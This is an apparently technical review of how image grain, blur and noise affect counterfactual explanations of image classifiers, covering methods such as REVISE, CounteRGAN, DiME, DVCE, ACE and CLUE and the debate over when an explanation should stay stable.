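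During the search, the classifier receives only decoded images. Since autoencoders tend to blur, the decoded copy of the grainy sign probably has little grain left, and the classifier may classify it differently from the photograph. If it outputs "50" for the photograph and "30" for the decoded copy, the search starts from a decision the engineer didn't ask about. If it outputs "80" for the copy, the search stops at once, and the only changes to the photograph are the autoencoder's errors.

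More generally, the edit has two parts:

x′ − x = [G(z) − G(z₀)] + [G(z₀) − x]

The search produces the first part, while encoding and decoding produce the second, which includes any grain they remove. Suppose grain changes each of the photograph's 150,528 values by an average of 8 out of 255, and closing the 3 changes 1,500 values by 150. Removing the grain then changes the values by a total of about 1.2 million, compared with 225,000 for closing the 3, so an engineer who subtracts one image from the other will see mostly grain.

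The distance term in the search copes better with grain than these totals suggest. If it uses squared distance, adding noise δ to the photograph gives

‖x + δ − G(z)‖² = ‖x − G(z)‖² + 2(x − G(z)) · δ + ‖δ‖²

The last term is the same for every code, so it can't influence the search. The positive and negative contributions to the middle term mostly cancel. For independent grain with a standard deviation of 10 and a closed digit like the one above, the middle term is typically about 0.3% of the first. Blur behaves differently because it changes neighbouring pixels together. If blur has half filled the gaps in the 3, closing them completely takes a smaller change than it would in a sharp photograph.

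Sahatova and colleagues suggest that the code of a perturbed digit may also follow a different gradient path to a different but still valid counterfactual image. This is their interpretation of the measurements, so it has more support than reasoning from the design alone, but they did not observe the paths directly.

*Clarity* (2022) compares REVISE with a variant whose classifier works directly on latent codes. The variant gave more realistic explanations and computed gradients up to ten times faster. It would also remove the mismatch between photograph and decoded copy, because the decision and the search would start from the same code, though a bad encoding would then affect both. But the variant requires training a new classifier, so it doesn't help an engineer who has to explain an existing one.

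### A GAN that outputs the edit: CounteRGAN

Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2020), in *CounteRGAN*, replace the search with a network G that takes the image and outputs the edit, so the counterfactual image is x + G(x). During training, a second network D tries to distinguish these images from real ones, and the classifier C scores them for the target class t. G learns by minimizing the average over training images of

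log(1 − D(x + G(x))) + log(1 − C_t(x + G(x))) + α‖G(x)‖₁ + β‖G(x)‖₂²

The first two terms fall as the image becomes more realistic and scores higher for the target class, while the last two penalize large edits. After training, the method needs only a single pass through G and no longer uses D or C.

Because G outputs only an edit, the photograph's grain carries over into the counterfactual image. Training does not encourage G to subtract the grain, since G's inputs and D's real examples come from the same collection. If that collection is clean, G is never trained on grainy images, and if it is grainy, D learns that real images have grain. Subtracting grain would also make the edit larger, which the penalty discourages.

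Noise can still change the edit, because a noisy image differs from the images G was trained on. A network that learned to close the gaps in clean 3s may treat specks as strokes. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes a GAN that can output either the edit or the whole counterfactual image. When it outputs the whole image, the input's noise is not copied over directly, and the network may keep it, remove it or turn it into another texture.

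After training, CounteRGAN does not use the classifier's current prediction, so it makes the same edit whether the classifier outputs "30" or "50" for the grainy sign, although the engineer will read that edit differently. REVISE can continue until the image reaches the target class, but CounteRGAN has no equivalent stopping rule, so a badly chosen edit fails to reach that class. Noise should therefore lower CounteRGAN's validity, and Sahatova and colleagues did find lower validity at higher noise levels in their digit experiments.

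### A learned map between latent codes: C3LT

The method of Khorram and Li, called C3LT, also does its learning in advance, but it makes the change in latent space. An encoder E turns the image into a code, a small network g moves the code towards the target class, and a pretrained generator G produces the image:

x′ = G(gⁿ(E(x)))

Here gⁿ means g applied n times in a row. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, Khorram and Li used a g with only two layers and trained it for particular pairs of classes, such as 3 and 8.

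As in CounteRGAN, the classifier is used only in training, so noise in the photograph can affect the counterfactual image only through E(x). If the sharp and grainy photographs get the same code, they get the same counterfactual image, and the grain disappears. If their codes differ, g can magnify or reduce the difference. If g stretches distances by 20% each time it is applied, a difference of 1 grows to about 2.5 after five applications. If g shrinks distances by 20% instead, the difference falls to about 0.33.

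Training probably limits how much g can shrink the differences that noise causes between codes. A second network, h, learns to reverse g's change, and training penalizes any difference between the original code and the code after the round trip. If g moved two different codes to the same place, h couldn't recover both. A difference caused by noise should therefore partly remain in the new code, at least for images similar to the training data. Nobody seems to have tested this.

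The predicted class matters more here than in CounteRGAN because it determines which map to use. If the classifier outputs "50" for the grainy 30, an engineer who trusts it would apply the 50-to-80 map to the code of a 30. *CounterFlow* (2026), a later method, learns a gradual transformation from source class to target class and uses both labels to direct it. A wrong source label could misdirect that transformation too.

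GANs often lack an encoder, in which case C3LT can search for the code whose image best matches the photograph, though this takes longer. If the search uses squared error, grain should do little harm to the match, for the same reason as in REVISE. If a sign is blurred, however, a generated 3 and a generated 8 may match it almost equally well. In their ImageNet experiments, Khorram and Li avoided encoding by drawing codes at random and using the GAN to generate the original images too. Those experiments show that C3LT can handle detailed images, but they included no photographs and so did not test the effect of photographic noise.

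### Why diffusion guidance needs a gradient at noisy images

A diffusion model turns a noisy image x_t into a slightly less noisy one by drawing from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, both of which depend on x_t. To steer the result towards a target class y′, guidance changes the mean to

μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y′ | x_t)

where p(y′ | x_t) is the classifier's score for the target class, ∇ is the gradient with respect to x_t, and s sets the strength. The gradient gives the direction in which small pixel changes raise the score fastest.

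This only works if the gradient is informative at x_t, which is far noisier than a dusk photograph. Halfway through, when ᾱ_t is 0.5, the image keeps 71% of its contrast and the sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 90 on a scale of 255 (assuming pixel values run from −1 to 1 inside the model, as is common). A classifier trained on ordinary photographs hasn't been trained on such images, so its gradient there may have little to do with digits. In ordinary image generation, people solve this by training a special classifier on images with sampling noise. That doesn't work for explanations, because the engineer wants to know about the classifier already in use.

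**DiME**, the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, makes a clean image for the classifier at every step. It adds sampling noise up to step 60 of 200 and then works backwards. After each guided step, it copies the current image, removes all the remaining noise from the copy without guidance, and computes the classifier's gradient on the result, x̂. Passing the gradient back through all those denoising steps would take too much memory, so DiME treats x_t as √ᾱ_t · x̂ plus sampling noise and approximates the gradient at x_t as the gradient at x̂ divided by √ᾱ_t. Even with this approximation, each attempt takes about 1,800 passes through the denoising network. If the result doesn't reach the target class, DiME tries again with more weight on the classifier.

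DiME computes its first gradient on the photograph itself, so noise affects that step directly. The later gradients come from denoised copies, which should contain less noise. A perceptual distance term and a small pixel-by-pixel distance term also pull the result back towards the photograph, including any noise in it.

**DVCE**, from Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, estimates the clean image in one step. The diffusion model predicts the noise ε̂ in x_t, and subtracting it gives

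x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

The gradient passes back through this single estimate. DVCE starts from step 100 of 200 and also includes a distance term. It scales the classifier's gradient and the distance gradient to length 1 before weighting them, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers. DVCE therefore takes the same step if grain halves the length of the classifier's gradient without changing its direction, but a change in direction still changes the step. DVCE also doesn't stop at the boundary, so a photograph that noise has moved closer to it may get about as large an edit as it would have without the noise.

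Guidance using a denoised image did not work for every classifier. With an ordinary Swin transformer, it produced little visible change, much like an adversarial perturbation. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to "noisy" gradients, by which they mean gradients with little recognisable structure. A classifier can have such gradients even on a sharp photograph.

DVCE's solution, cone projection, uses a second classifier that resists adversarial perturbations. Let v be the gradient of the explained classifier and w that of the robust one. If w lies within 30° of v, DVCE follows w. Otherwise it follows the direction closest to w within 30° of v. For gradients at right angles, this is 0.87 times the direction of v plus 0.5 times that of w. A small enough step in this direction still raises the explained classifier's target score. If photographic noise disturbs v more than w, the projection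 might make the edit steadier, but part of the edit would come from a classifier the engineer didn't ask about.

**ACE**, introduced in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, puts the diffusion model in front of the classifier as a filter F, which adds a little sampling noise to an image and then removes it. An adversarial attack changes a copy x′ of the photograph until the classifier assigns F(x′) to the target class. Since F removes very fine patterns, the attack has to make changes that F does not remove. The gradient passes back through the whole filter, which is feasible because F uses only a few steps, such as 5 out of 50 for small face images.

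ACE then marks the regions where x′ differs most from the photograph. The diffusion model redraws those regions, and the rest of the photograph stays unchanged. Grain shouldn't affect the marking much, because x′ and the photograph contain the same grain, which cancels in the difference. But the diffusion model is likely to smooth away the grain inside the marked regions. The engineer could get a clean 8 on an otherwise grainy sign and have no way to tell whether the classifier responded to the digit or to the smoothness.

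Like REVISE, ACE has the problem that its attack uses the classifier's response to a cleaned image, which may differ from the response to the photograph. In a test on smiling, 99.8% of the attacked images reached the target class, but only 93.4% did after the diffusion model processed them again with its full set of steps. The test used ordinary face photographs, so it shows that the denoiser can undo an edit, but its effect on grain or blur is still an inference.

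### Grain and sampling noise in the same image

Once a diffusion method has added its own noise to a grainy photograph, the image contains both kinds:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · (x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Only the grain, δ, came from the camera. If it has standard deviation σ, it contributes ᾱ_t · σ² to the noise variance, while sampling noise contributes 1 − ᾱ_t. Suppose σ is 0.1, or about 13 on a scale of 255. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, grain makes up 1% of the noise variance, and a denoiser will probably remove it with the rest. If the method adds only a little noise, so that ᾱ_t is 0.98, grain makes up about a third of the variance. The image is then noisier than the denoiser's training images at that step, and some of the grain may survive.

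This calculation fits independent Gaussian grain, but blur and compression don't look like sampling noise. A diffusion model trained on sharp photographs may well sharpen a blurred sign, which requires adding strokes that the photograph no longer contains. If a 3 and an 8 are hard to tell apart, guidance towards "80" probably determines which strokes the model adds. The edit then mixes restoration with a change of class, and subtracting one image from the other won't separate the two.

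Sampling noise also makes two runs on the same photograph produce different explanations. Jeanneret and colleagues consider this an advantage, since several explanations may reveal more than one. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* measured the effect by changing only the random numbers and comparing the results with a perceptual distance. The average distance was 0.213 for DiME and 0.110 for ACE without its redrawing step. DiME adds more noise, which gives it more freedom to change the image, including the background. An engineer who runs DiME once on a sharp photograph and once on a grainy one can't attribute the whole difference to the grain. Using the same random numbers for both would help, as would comparing many runs of each.

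### The 2023 evaluation of diffusion guidance

The best evidence that guidance needs more than an ordinary gradient comes from Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. They used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and six trained classifiers, plus a copy of AlexNet with random weights. They took 50 validation photographs from each of six classes, such as cheetah and mashed potato, and turned each photograph towards 11 target classes for each classifier. They repeated this with and without the one-step clean estimate, and with and without cone projection, producing 92,400 images.

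Their main comparison uses one closely related target per source class, such as leopard for cheetah. The table gives validity with and without the clean estimate, using cone projection in both cases. I computed the "without" column from the reported changes. The last column gives the share of images made with the estimate that other trained classifiers also assigned to the target class.

| Classifier | Altered images in training | With estimate | Without | Other classifiers agree |
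|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | adversarial perturbations | 84% | 84% | 66–76% |
| UNet | sampling noise | 99% | 99% | 36–57% |
| AlexNet | neither | 99% | 91% | 32–43% |
| ConvNeXt-L | neither | 95% | 37% | 28–54% |
| Swin-L | neither | 90% | 35% | 30–64% |
| SimCLR | neither | 45% | 0% | 7–20% |

Väth and colleagues describe the first two classifiers as trained on noisy images, but only the UNet's training matched the sampling noise. Without the estimate, neither lost validity, but ConvNeXt and Swin each lost more than half and SimCLR lost all of it. For these last three, a gradient computed directly on a very noisy image guided the sampling poorly.

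AlexNet doesn't fit the pattern, since it lost only 8 points without any such training. Väth and colleagues suspect that a small-capacity network is robust to noise because it learns few features. That seems doubtful, because AlexNet's high error rates are the baseline for ImageNet-C. Perhaps a classifier can often misclassify noisy images and still have a gradient that leads towards the target class.

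ConvNeXt assigned 95% of its counterfactual images to the target class, but the other classifiers assigned at most 54% of them to that class. Without cone projection, the share fell to between 1% and 20% for the other classifiers, but only to 83% for ConvNeXt. Most of the visible change of class therefore depended on the robust classifier.

The AlexNet with random weights never assigned an image to the target class, yet trained classifiers assigned 14% to 23% of the counterfactual images generated for it to that class. Without cone projection, they assigned at most 4%. A method with cone projection can thus produce a convincing leopard even when the classifier it explains is untrained. If realistic noise made a classifier's gradient uninformative, the counterfactual image might look convincing for the same reason.

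This evaluation used ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the only noise added was sampling noise. It shows that heavy Gaussian noise can spoil the gradients behind counterfactual images, but not how much motion blur or the grain in photographs taken at dusk would spoil them. Swin's validity fell from 90% to 55% with unrelated targets, such as guacamole for a cheetah, so noise that changes a method's choice of target could also affect whether the method succeeds.

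The evaluation covers the components of DVCE and DiME as of 2023, and other methods have since changed how guidance works. Kirilenko and colleagues describe a method that runs the diffusion process on latent codes and filters the gradients through a "consensus" mechanism. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses classifier gradients to choose which regions may change. This could keep grain outside those regions out of the edit, but grain that alters the gradients could also change which regions are chosen. *CounterFlow* learns from pairs of images and their labels, so its training loss doesn't depend on a classifier's gradient at noisy intermediate images. The figures for ConvNeXt and Swin shouldn't be applied to any of these newer methods.

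### Noise in the training data

Noise can also affect the counterfactual image of a clean photograph, because the classifier and the generator may have learned from noisy ones. Suppose most 80 signs in the classifier's training data were photographed at night, so their images are grainy. The classifier may then treat grain as evidence for "80", and a faithful edit would add grain to the photograph of the 30 sign. A generator trained on clean photographs can't easily add grain, and ACE's filter would tend to remove it. The engineer would see the 3 closed into an 8 but wouldn't learn that the classifier also relies on grain.

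If only the generator learned from such photographs, the opposite error occurs. Few of the 80s in its training data lacked grain, so it adds grain along with the new digit, even though the classifier ignores grain. The engineer then suspects a shortcut that doesn't exist. If both models learned from the same photographs, as in Joshi and colleagues' design, the generator may add grain whether or not the classifier uses it.

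The two influences combine in the version of CounteRGAN for classifiers whose gradients are unavailable. This version weights each real training image by the classifier's score for the target class. Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that, under ideal training, the generator's output matches the weighted distribution of training images. Suppose the target class is the "80" sign, and the data include 100 photographs of "80" signs that score 0.9 and 200 grainy photographs of other signs that score 0.3, while everything else scores 0. The total weights are 90 and 60, so grainy photographs of the wrong sign make up 40% of what the generator learns to imitate.

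Experiments have shown that the choice of training images changes how a classifier's decisions respond to noise, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. The effect on counterfactual images is inferred from those results, and the separate effect of noise in the generator's training data is inferred from the design alone. Testing these inferences would require training the classifier and the generator on clean and noisy images in all four combinations, then comparing the edits to the same sharp photographs.

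## When an explanation ought to change with the noise

Suppose the engineer gets different edits for the sharp and the grainy photograph of the same 30 sign. Most work on stability would count this against the method that produced them. The usual argument goes like this:

1. Noise leaves the true class of an image unchanged.
2. Similar images deserve similar explanations.
3. So if noise changes the explanation, the explanation is faulty.

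According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), users generally expect explanations to be stable under minor changes to the input. But researchers sometimes assume that explanations should be stable instead of arguing for it. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) raises the question of whether counterfactuals should stay the same after slight changes or vary to reflect them. It mentions research on climate change and sea turtles, where one may want explanations to be sensitive to temperature, but then assumes that slight changes, including random noise, matter little or not at all.

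### The true class and the classifier's grounds

Realistic noise leaves the true class unchanged by definition, but it can change the classifier's reasons for its prediction, and the explanation should then change too. Suppose the classifier outputs "30" for a sharp photograph of a speed-limit sign because of the digit 3. In a blurred photograph, the gaps in the 3 have filled in, and the classifier still outputs "30", but now because there is a house behind the sign instead of the open sky it associates with 80 signs. Closing the 3 to make an 8 would now misrepresent the decision, and a faithful edit would replace the house with sky.

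*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about saliency maps, which highlight the regions that matter most to a model's decision. Flipping or rotating an image may lead a model to predict the same class from a different region, and a faithful map should show that change. The paper covers neither noise nor counterfactual images, but the reasoning seems to apply to them too.

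The argument therefore holds only if noise doesn't change which features the classifier's decision depends on. That may be true of some classifiers but not others.

A theorem in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) supports a weaker version of the argument. It applies to explanations that assign each feature a number for its contribution to the score. Suppose painting over the digit lowers the "30" score by 0.30 in the sharp photograph and by 0.28 in the grainy one, while the explanation credits the digit with 0.30 and 0.05. The explanation has changed by 0.25 and the classifier's response by only 0.02, so the explanation's errors on the two photographs must add up to at least 0.23. More generally, an explanation that is much more sensitive than the classifier to small changes in an image must be wrong on some nearby image. By the same arithmetic, an explanation can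 also be too stable. If the classifier's response had fallen to 0.05 in the grainy photograph and the explanation had stayed at 0.30, the explanation would be wrong by 0.25.

### Several right answers

The argument also assumes that each image has one right explanation. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Getting a CLUE* that a single input can have several counterfactuals. When they started their search from slightly different latent codes, they got different counterfactual images for the same input without adding noise to it.

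Two nearly identical images can have very different counterfactuals, even when both counterfactuals are correct. Suppose an image has only one pixel, and the classifier outputs "30" if the pixel's value is between −1 and 1, and "80" otherwise. The nearest counterfactual to 0.01 is at 1, and the nearest to −0.01 is at −1. The images are 0.02 apart and their counterfactuals are 2 apart, 100 times as far. This ratio grows without limit as the two images move closer together on either side of 0.

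The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) reports a general result of this kind by Leofante and Potyka. A method that returns a single counterfactual for each input may be unable to keep the distance between counterfactuals within a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. Leofante and Potyka suggest returning a diverse set instead, and prove that, under some assumptions, similar inputs then get sets that contain similar counterfactuals. In the one-pixel example, both images would get the set {−1, 1}. *δ-CLUE* (2021) generates diverse sets of counterfactuals for inputs that a classifier is unsure about.

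So different edits for the sharp and the grainy photograph don't prove that either edit is wrong. The engineer can test each edit on the other photograph. If both edits make the classifier read both photographs as an 80, the method has probably picked a different valid edit each time. That is still a nuisance, because someone who sees only one edit per photograph may conclude that the grain changed what the classifier relies on.

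### What the explanation is for

Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that robustness is desirable to the extent that we want to find real patterns in the world. A pathologist using a classifier to learn what distinguishes two kinds of tissue needs a pattern that persists in the next scan. An engineer debugging the classifier wants to know what it does with a particular photograph, including any odd behaviour. Hancox-Li also warns that non-robust explanations can be a moral hazard in some contexts, which seems right wherever someone could rerun a method until it gave a convenient answer.

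*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more favourable to stability, and argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones, because some findings should then hold across different interpretations. Stability is plausible as evidence of faithfulness, since an accident of one random start is unlikely to show up every time, but it can't establish faithfulness. A method that returned the same stock photograph of an 80 sign for every image would be perfectly stable and always reach the target class, but it would reveal nothing about the classifier.

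### Four cases

Whether the explanation should change depends on whether the noise changed the predicted class or the classifier's grounds for predicting it. In each example below, the sign is actually a 30. When the classifier outputs "30", the target class is "80". If noise has already changed the output to "80", the target class is "30", because the engineer wants to know what would restore the correct prediction.

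| Predicted class | Grounds | Example | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Faint grain. The classifier outputs "30" because the 3 is open. | Closes the 3, as in the sharp photograph |
| Same | Changed | Blur fills the gaps in the 3. The classifier outputs "30" because a house is behind the sign. | Replaces the house with sky |
| Changed | Same | Specks fill the gaps in the 3. The classifier still goes by the digit, but outputs "80". | Clears the specks from the gaps |
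| Changed | Changed | Grain covers the photograph. The classifier outputs "80" because most 80 signs in its training data were grainy. | Smooths the whole photograph and leaves the digit alone |

The usual argument holds only for faint grain that changes neither the prediction nor the grounds for it. Even then, the edit may need to be slightly stronger or weaker.

The two photographs that the classifier labels "80" would look similar to the engineer, but they need different remedies. If specks have made the 3 look like an 8, a better camera might help. If the classifier treats grain as evidence for "80", the engineer should fix the training data. A generator that redraws the whole sign without grain would restore "30" in both photographs and hide the difference between the two causes.

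Stability tests mostly leave out these two cases. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found that all the input-perturbation tests it covered kept the model's predictions the same or nearly so. This is sensible, since one explanation shouldn't be expected to fit two different decisions. But a test that keeps only the prediction fixed can't distinguish faint grain from blur that has changed the model's reasons for its prediction, and it will penalise a faithful method for reporting that change.

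Telling those two apart requires evidence from outside the explanation under test. Otherwise, anyone could defend an unstable method by saying that the classifier's grounds had changed. The engineer could paste sky behind the sign in both photographs, then close the 3 in both, and compare how much each alteration moves the score. The answer will often be a matter of degree, with the digit counting somewhat less in the blurred photograph and the background somewhat more.

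### Retraining, execution and the choice of model

"Robust counterfactual" can mean several things, and most research on the subject isn't about noise in the image explained. Jiang and colleagues list 35 methods under four headings:

- **Model changes (18 methods).** After someone retrains the classifier, the counterfactual should still get the same class. If the altered sign is an "80" for this year's classifier, it should be one for next year's too.
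- **Noisy execution (9 methods).** A small change to the counterfactual itself shouldn't alter its class. If a bank tells an applicant to earn £5,342.04 more, a raise of slightly less or more should also do.
- **Input changes (5 methods).** Similar inputs with the same predicted class should get similar counterfactuals. This is the kind at issue with the sharp and grainy photographs.
- **Model multiplicity (3 methods).** Several classifiers may be about equally accurate on the same task. The counterfactual should work for more than one of them.

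All of these kinds of robustness, except robustness to input changes, concern whether a single counterfactual remains valid. An altered sign with a clear 8 might keep its class through retraining and added grain, even if the same method would have darkened the rim instead when given the grainy photograph. Its robustness to input changes, or stability, would then be poor even though its other kinds of robustness were excellent. Jiang and colleagues cite work showing that, for linear models, robustness to model changes and robustness to noisy execution are in general independent, even though both concern validity.

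Noisy execution matters most when a person has to carry out the recommended change. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) gives the example of a patient advised to lower their blood pressure. Dehydration or another medicine may also shift the blood pressure, so a target just across the decision boundary is risky. The paper uses tabular data, whereas people don't usually carry out the change shown in a counterfactual image. The nearest equivalent for images is probably saving the counterfactual as a JPEG, which could push it back over the boundary.

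Some of the reasons for wanting stability also come from decisions about people. One concern in the survey is that a lender could train a network whose counterfactuals consistently require smaller changes from one group than from another. Fairness is a good reason to give similar applicants similar advice, but it doesn't apply to two photographs of a sign. None of the studies in the survey tested whether unstable counterfactuals bother users. For input changes, most of the studies try to reduce what *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) calls local instability, the expected distance between the counterfactual of an input and that of a perturbed copy.

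### Invariance and equivariance

Even if the classifier's grounds survive, it isn't obvious what should stay the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, distinguish two possibilities. Let g be a transformation of the input x, and e(x) its explanation. Then

- e is invariant if e(g·x) = e(x)
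- e is equivariant if e(g·x) = g·e(x)

Their example is an electrocardiogram. Shifting the recording in time doesn't change the heartbeat, and a suitable classifier gives the same output. If the explanation is a list of the training examples that most influenced the output, it should also stay the same, which is called invariance. A map of the most important parts of the signal should instead shift with the recording, which is called equivariance.

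For counterfactual images, the right behaviour depends on the transformation. If someone shifts the photograph of the sign ten pixels to the right, both the edit and the counterfactual image should shift too. If the camera adds grain, the edit e should stay the same, and the counterfactual image should keep the grain. Blur is a weighted average of nearby pixels, so blurring a sum gives the sum of the blurred parts:

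B(x + e) = Bx + Be

The blurred photograph Bx should therefore get the blurred edit Be. By this standard, a method that draws a crisp 8 on a blurred sign has changed its explanation, even if the classifier assigns the edited image to the target class.

Noise doesn't quite fit the theory, which covers transformations that lose no information and that another transformation can undo. Blur and compression usually discard detail for good. Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested saliency maps, influential training examples and concepts rather than counterfactual images, and they did so under shifts, rotations, reflections and reorderings.

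They advise enforcing invariance only if the classifier itself is invariant, which agrees with the table of cases. They also found that a nearly invariant classifier can have explanations that are far from equivariant. In one network, the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their equivariance. Most searches for counterfactual images follow gradients, so a photograph whose scores barely change under grain might still get a very different edit. This is an inference from other kinds of explanation and would need testing.

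### When the noise is the reason

If the classifier outputs "80" because the photograph is grainy, a faithful edit removes the grain. But many generators, probably including REVISE, remove grain regardless of its effect on the output. An edit that removes grain is therefore evidence about the classifier only if the same method leaves grain in place when it doesn't affect the output.

More often, noise makes the classifier less sure of its answer without changing it. The engineer may then want to know why the classifier is unsure more than what separates a 30 from an 80. Antorán and colleagues recommend explaining the uncertainty in such cases. An uncertain prediction may well be wrong, and they argue that random aspects of training, such as the initial weights, disproportionately affect its explanation. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*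 (2021) goes further and recommends explaining a prediction only after explaining its uncertainty.

The method of Antorán and colleagues, called CLUE, searches for a latent code z that minimises

H(y | G(z)) + d(G(z), x₀)

where G(z) is the decoded image, H is the classifier's uncertainty about its class and d is the distance from the original image x₀. There is no target class. For handwritten digits, the result is typically a clearer digit, for example one with a corrected lower half.

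Antorán and colleagues also tested how CLUE depends on its autoencoder. When the autoencoder had low capacity, encoding and decoding a digit was enough to reduce the classifier's uncertainty considerably. The edits then included details that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce but that had nothing to do with why the classifier was unsure. The digits had no added noise, but an autoencoder that can't reproduce grain would presumably cause the same problem.

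### Pohland and Tomlin's study of degraded images

In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) applied a similar idea to degraded images. CLUE had already used counterfactual images to explain low confidence on handwritten digits in 2020, although Pohland and Tomlin believed they were the first to do so. Their study is still one of the few to make counterfactual images from images with even roughly realistic noise.

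They measure confidence with a competency score from an earlier paper. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, wanted an estimate of the probability that a classifier's answer is correct, including on images unlike its training data. They train an autoencoder on the classifier's training images and assume that it will reconstruct unfamiliar images badly. The score is

p_max · Σ_c p_c · [1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z)]

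Here p_c is the classifier's score for class c, p_max is its highest score for any class, and ℓ is the autoencoder's error on the image. On held-out images of class c, that error has mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They choose z so that the average score on held-out images matches the classifier's accuracy.

Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 4 for every class, z is 1, and the classifier outputs "30" with confidence 0.95 for both photographs. If the autoencoder's error is 12 on the sharp photograph, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the competency is 0.95. If the error is 26 on the grainy photograph, the bracket is 0.31 and the competency is 0.29. The competency score can therefore fall even if the classifier's confidence doesn't, so a counterfactual image that raises the score explains the classifier and the autoencoder together.

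**The five methods** all try to produce a similar image whose competency is above a threshold, and none of them trains on low-competency images.

- Image gradient descent changes the pixels step by step to raise the competency, with a penalty for looking different from the original.
- Feature gradient descent also changes the pixels, but the penalty is for changing the features that feed the classifier's last layer.
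- Autoencoder reconstruction encodes and decodes the image, without any search.
- Latent gradient descent starts from the image's latent code and changes the code to raise the competency of the decoded image.
- Latent nearest neighbours finds the most similar code among the held-out images and decodes that one instead.

One dataset contains images of a simulated lunar landscape, which the classifier sorts by region, such as smooth terrain or the inside of a crater. The other contains German speed limit signs in seven classes from 30 to 120 km/h. Pohland and Tomlin collected 600 low-competency images for each dataset, 100 for each of six causes. They simulated five of the causes by changing the brightness, contrast or saturation of good images, adding random noise, or pixelating them. The sixth cause was unfamiliar content, such as an astronaut or a 20 km/h sign, which is a change of subject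 rather than noise.

The table shows the share of counterfactual images that reached high competency, their perceptual loss (a trained network's estimate of how different they look from the originals) and their Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures how much a set of images differs from a set of real ones, so a lower FID means more realistic images.

| Method | Success, lunar | Success, signs | Perceptual loss, lunar | Perceptual loss, signs | FID, lunar | FID, signs |
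|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10.81 | 29.79 |
| Image gradient descent | 80.00% | 98.33% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 12.39 | 83.64 |
| Feature gradient descent | 81.33% | 95.83% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 10.97 | 80.11 |
| Reconstruction | 88.67% | 74.67% | 0.59 | 0.49 | 2.63 | 8.65 |
| Latent gradient descent | 98.33% | 100% | 0.59 | 0.47 | 2.61 | 8.48 |
| Latent nearest neighbours | 99.50% | 91.33% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 2.50 | 9.18 |

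Latent gradient descent was the most reliable method overall. Reconstruction and nearest neighbours were faster, taking under 0.02 seconds per image compared with 1 to 5 seconds for the three searches.

The two methods that stayed closest to the originals produced the least realistic images, partly because the originals were already unrealistic. Staying close to a noisy image means keeping its noise, so proximity and realism conflict more for degraded images than for clean ones, where staying close to the original tends to keep the image realistic.

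Keeping the noise can't be the whole explanation, though, since the signs altered by image gradient descent were much less realistic than the degraded originals. They looked almost the same as the originals, with a perceptual loss of 0.01, but the classifier's features changed a lot (their average similarity to the original features was 0.54, where 1 means no change in direction). A tiny visible change with a large effect inside the network is typical of adversarial perturbations. Pohland and Tomlin also report that some of these images have strange artefacts, while others differ from the original in ways that are hard to see.

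The other three methods produce only images from the decoder, which learned from good images. Judged by eye, they often corrected the actual fault, for example by darkening overexposed images or removing noise. But the comparison favours them in two ways. First, the same autoencoder helps to compute the competency score, and it can probably reconstruct its own output fairly well, though a quarter of the reconstructed signs still scored too low. Second, FID compares the results with the held-out images, and the nearest-neighbour method decodes those same images.

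It is also unclear how much these corrections reveal about the classifier. Reconstruction would remove grain even from an image that the classifier handles well. Pohland and Tomlin made counterfactual images only for low-competency images, so their results can't be compared with corrections to images the classifier handles well. None of the five methods has to preserve the predicted class. When the original was a 20 sign, the decoder replaced the 2 with a digit from a familiar sign.

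Pohland and Tomlin then tested whether the counterfactual images helped a multimodal language model, LLaMA 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, name the cause of low competency. They gave the model either the original image alone or the original beside a counterfactual from one of the three decoder-based methods, and asked it to explain the low confidence in one sentence. They then judged whether the answer was correct. The ranges in the table cover the three methods.

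| Cause | Lunar, original alone | Lunar, with counterfactual | Signs, original alone | Signs, with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | 8% | 21–28% | 2% | 0–1% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7–10% | 4% | 12–21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8–13% | 0% | 1–3% |
| Saturation | 1% | 7–14% | 0% | 11–14% |
| Noise | 6% | 73–82% | 10% | 64–74% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 77–87% | 98% | 81% |
| Average | 18.8% | 34.7–37.2% | 19.0% | 29.2–30.8% |

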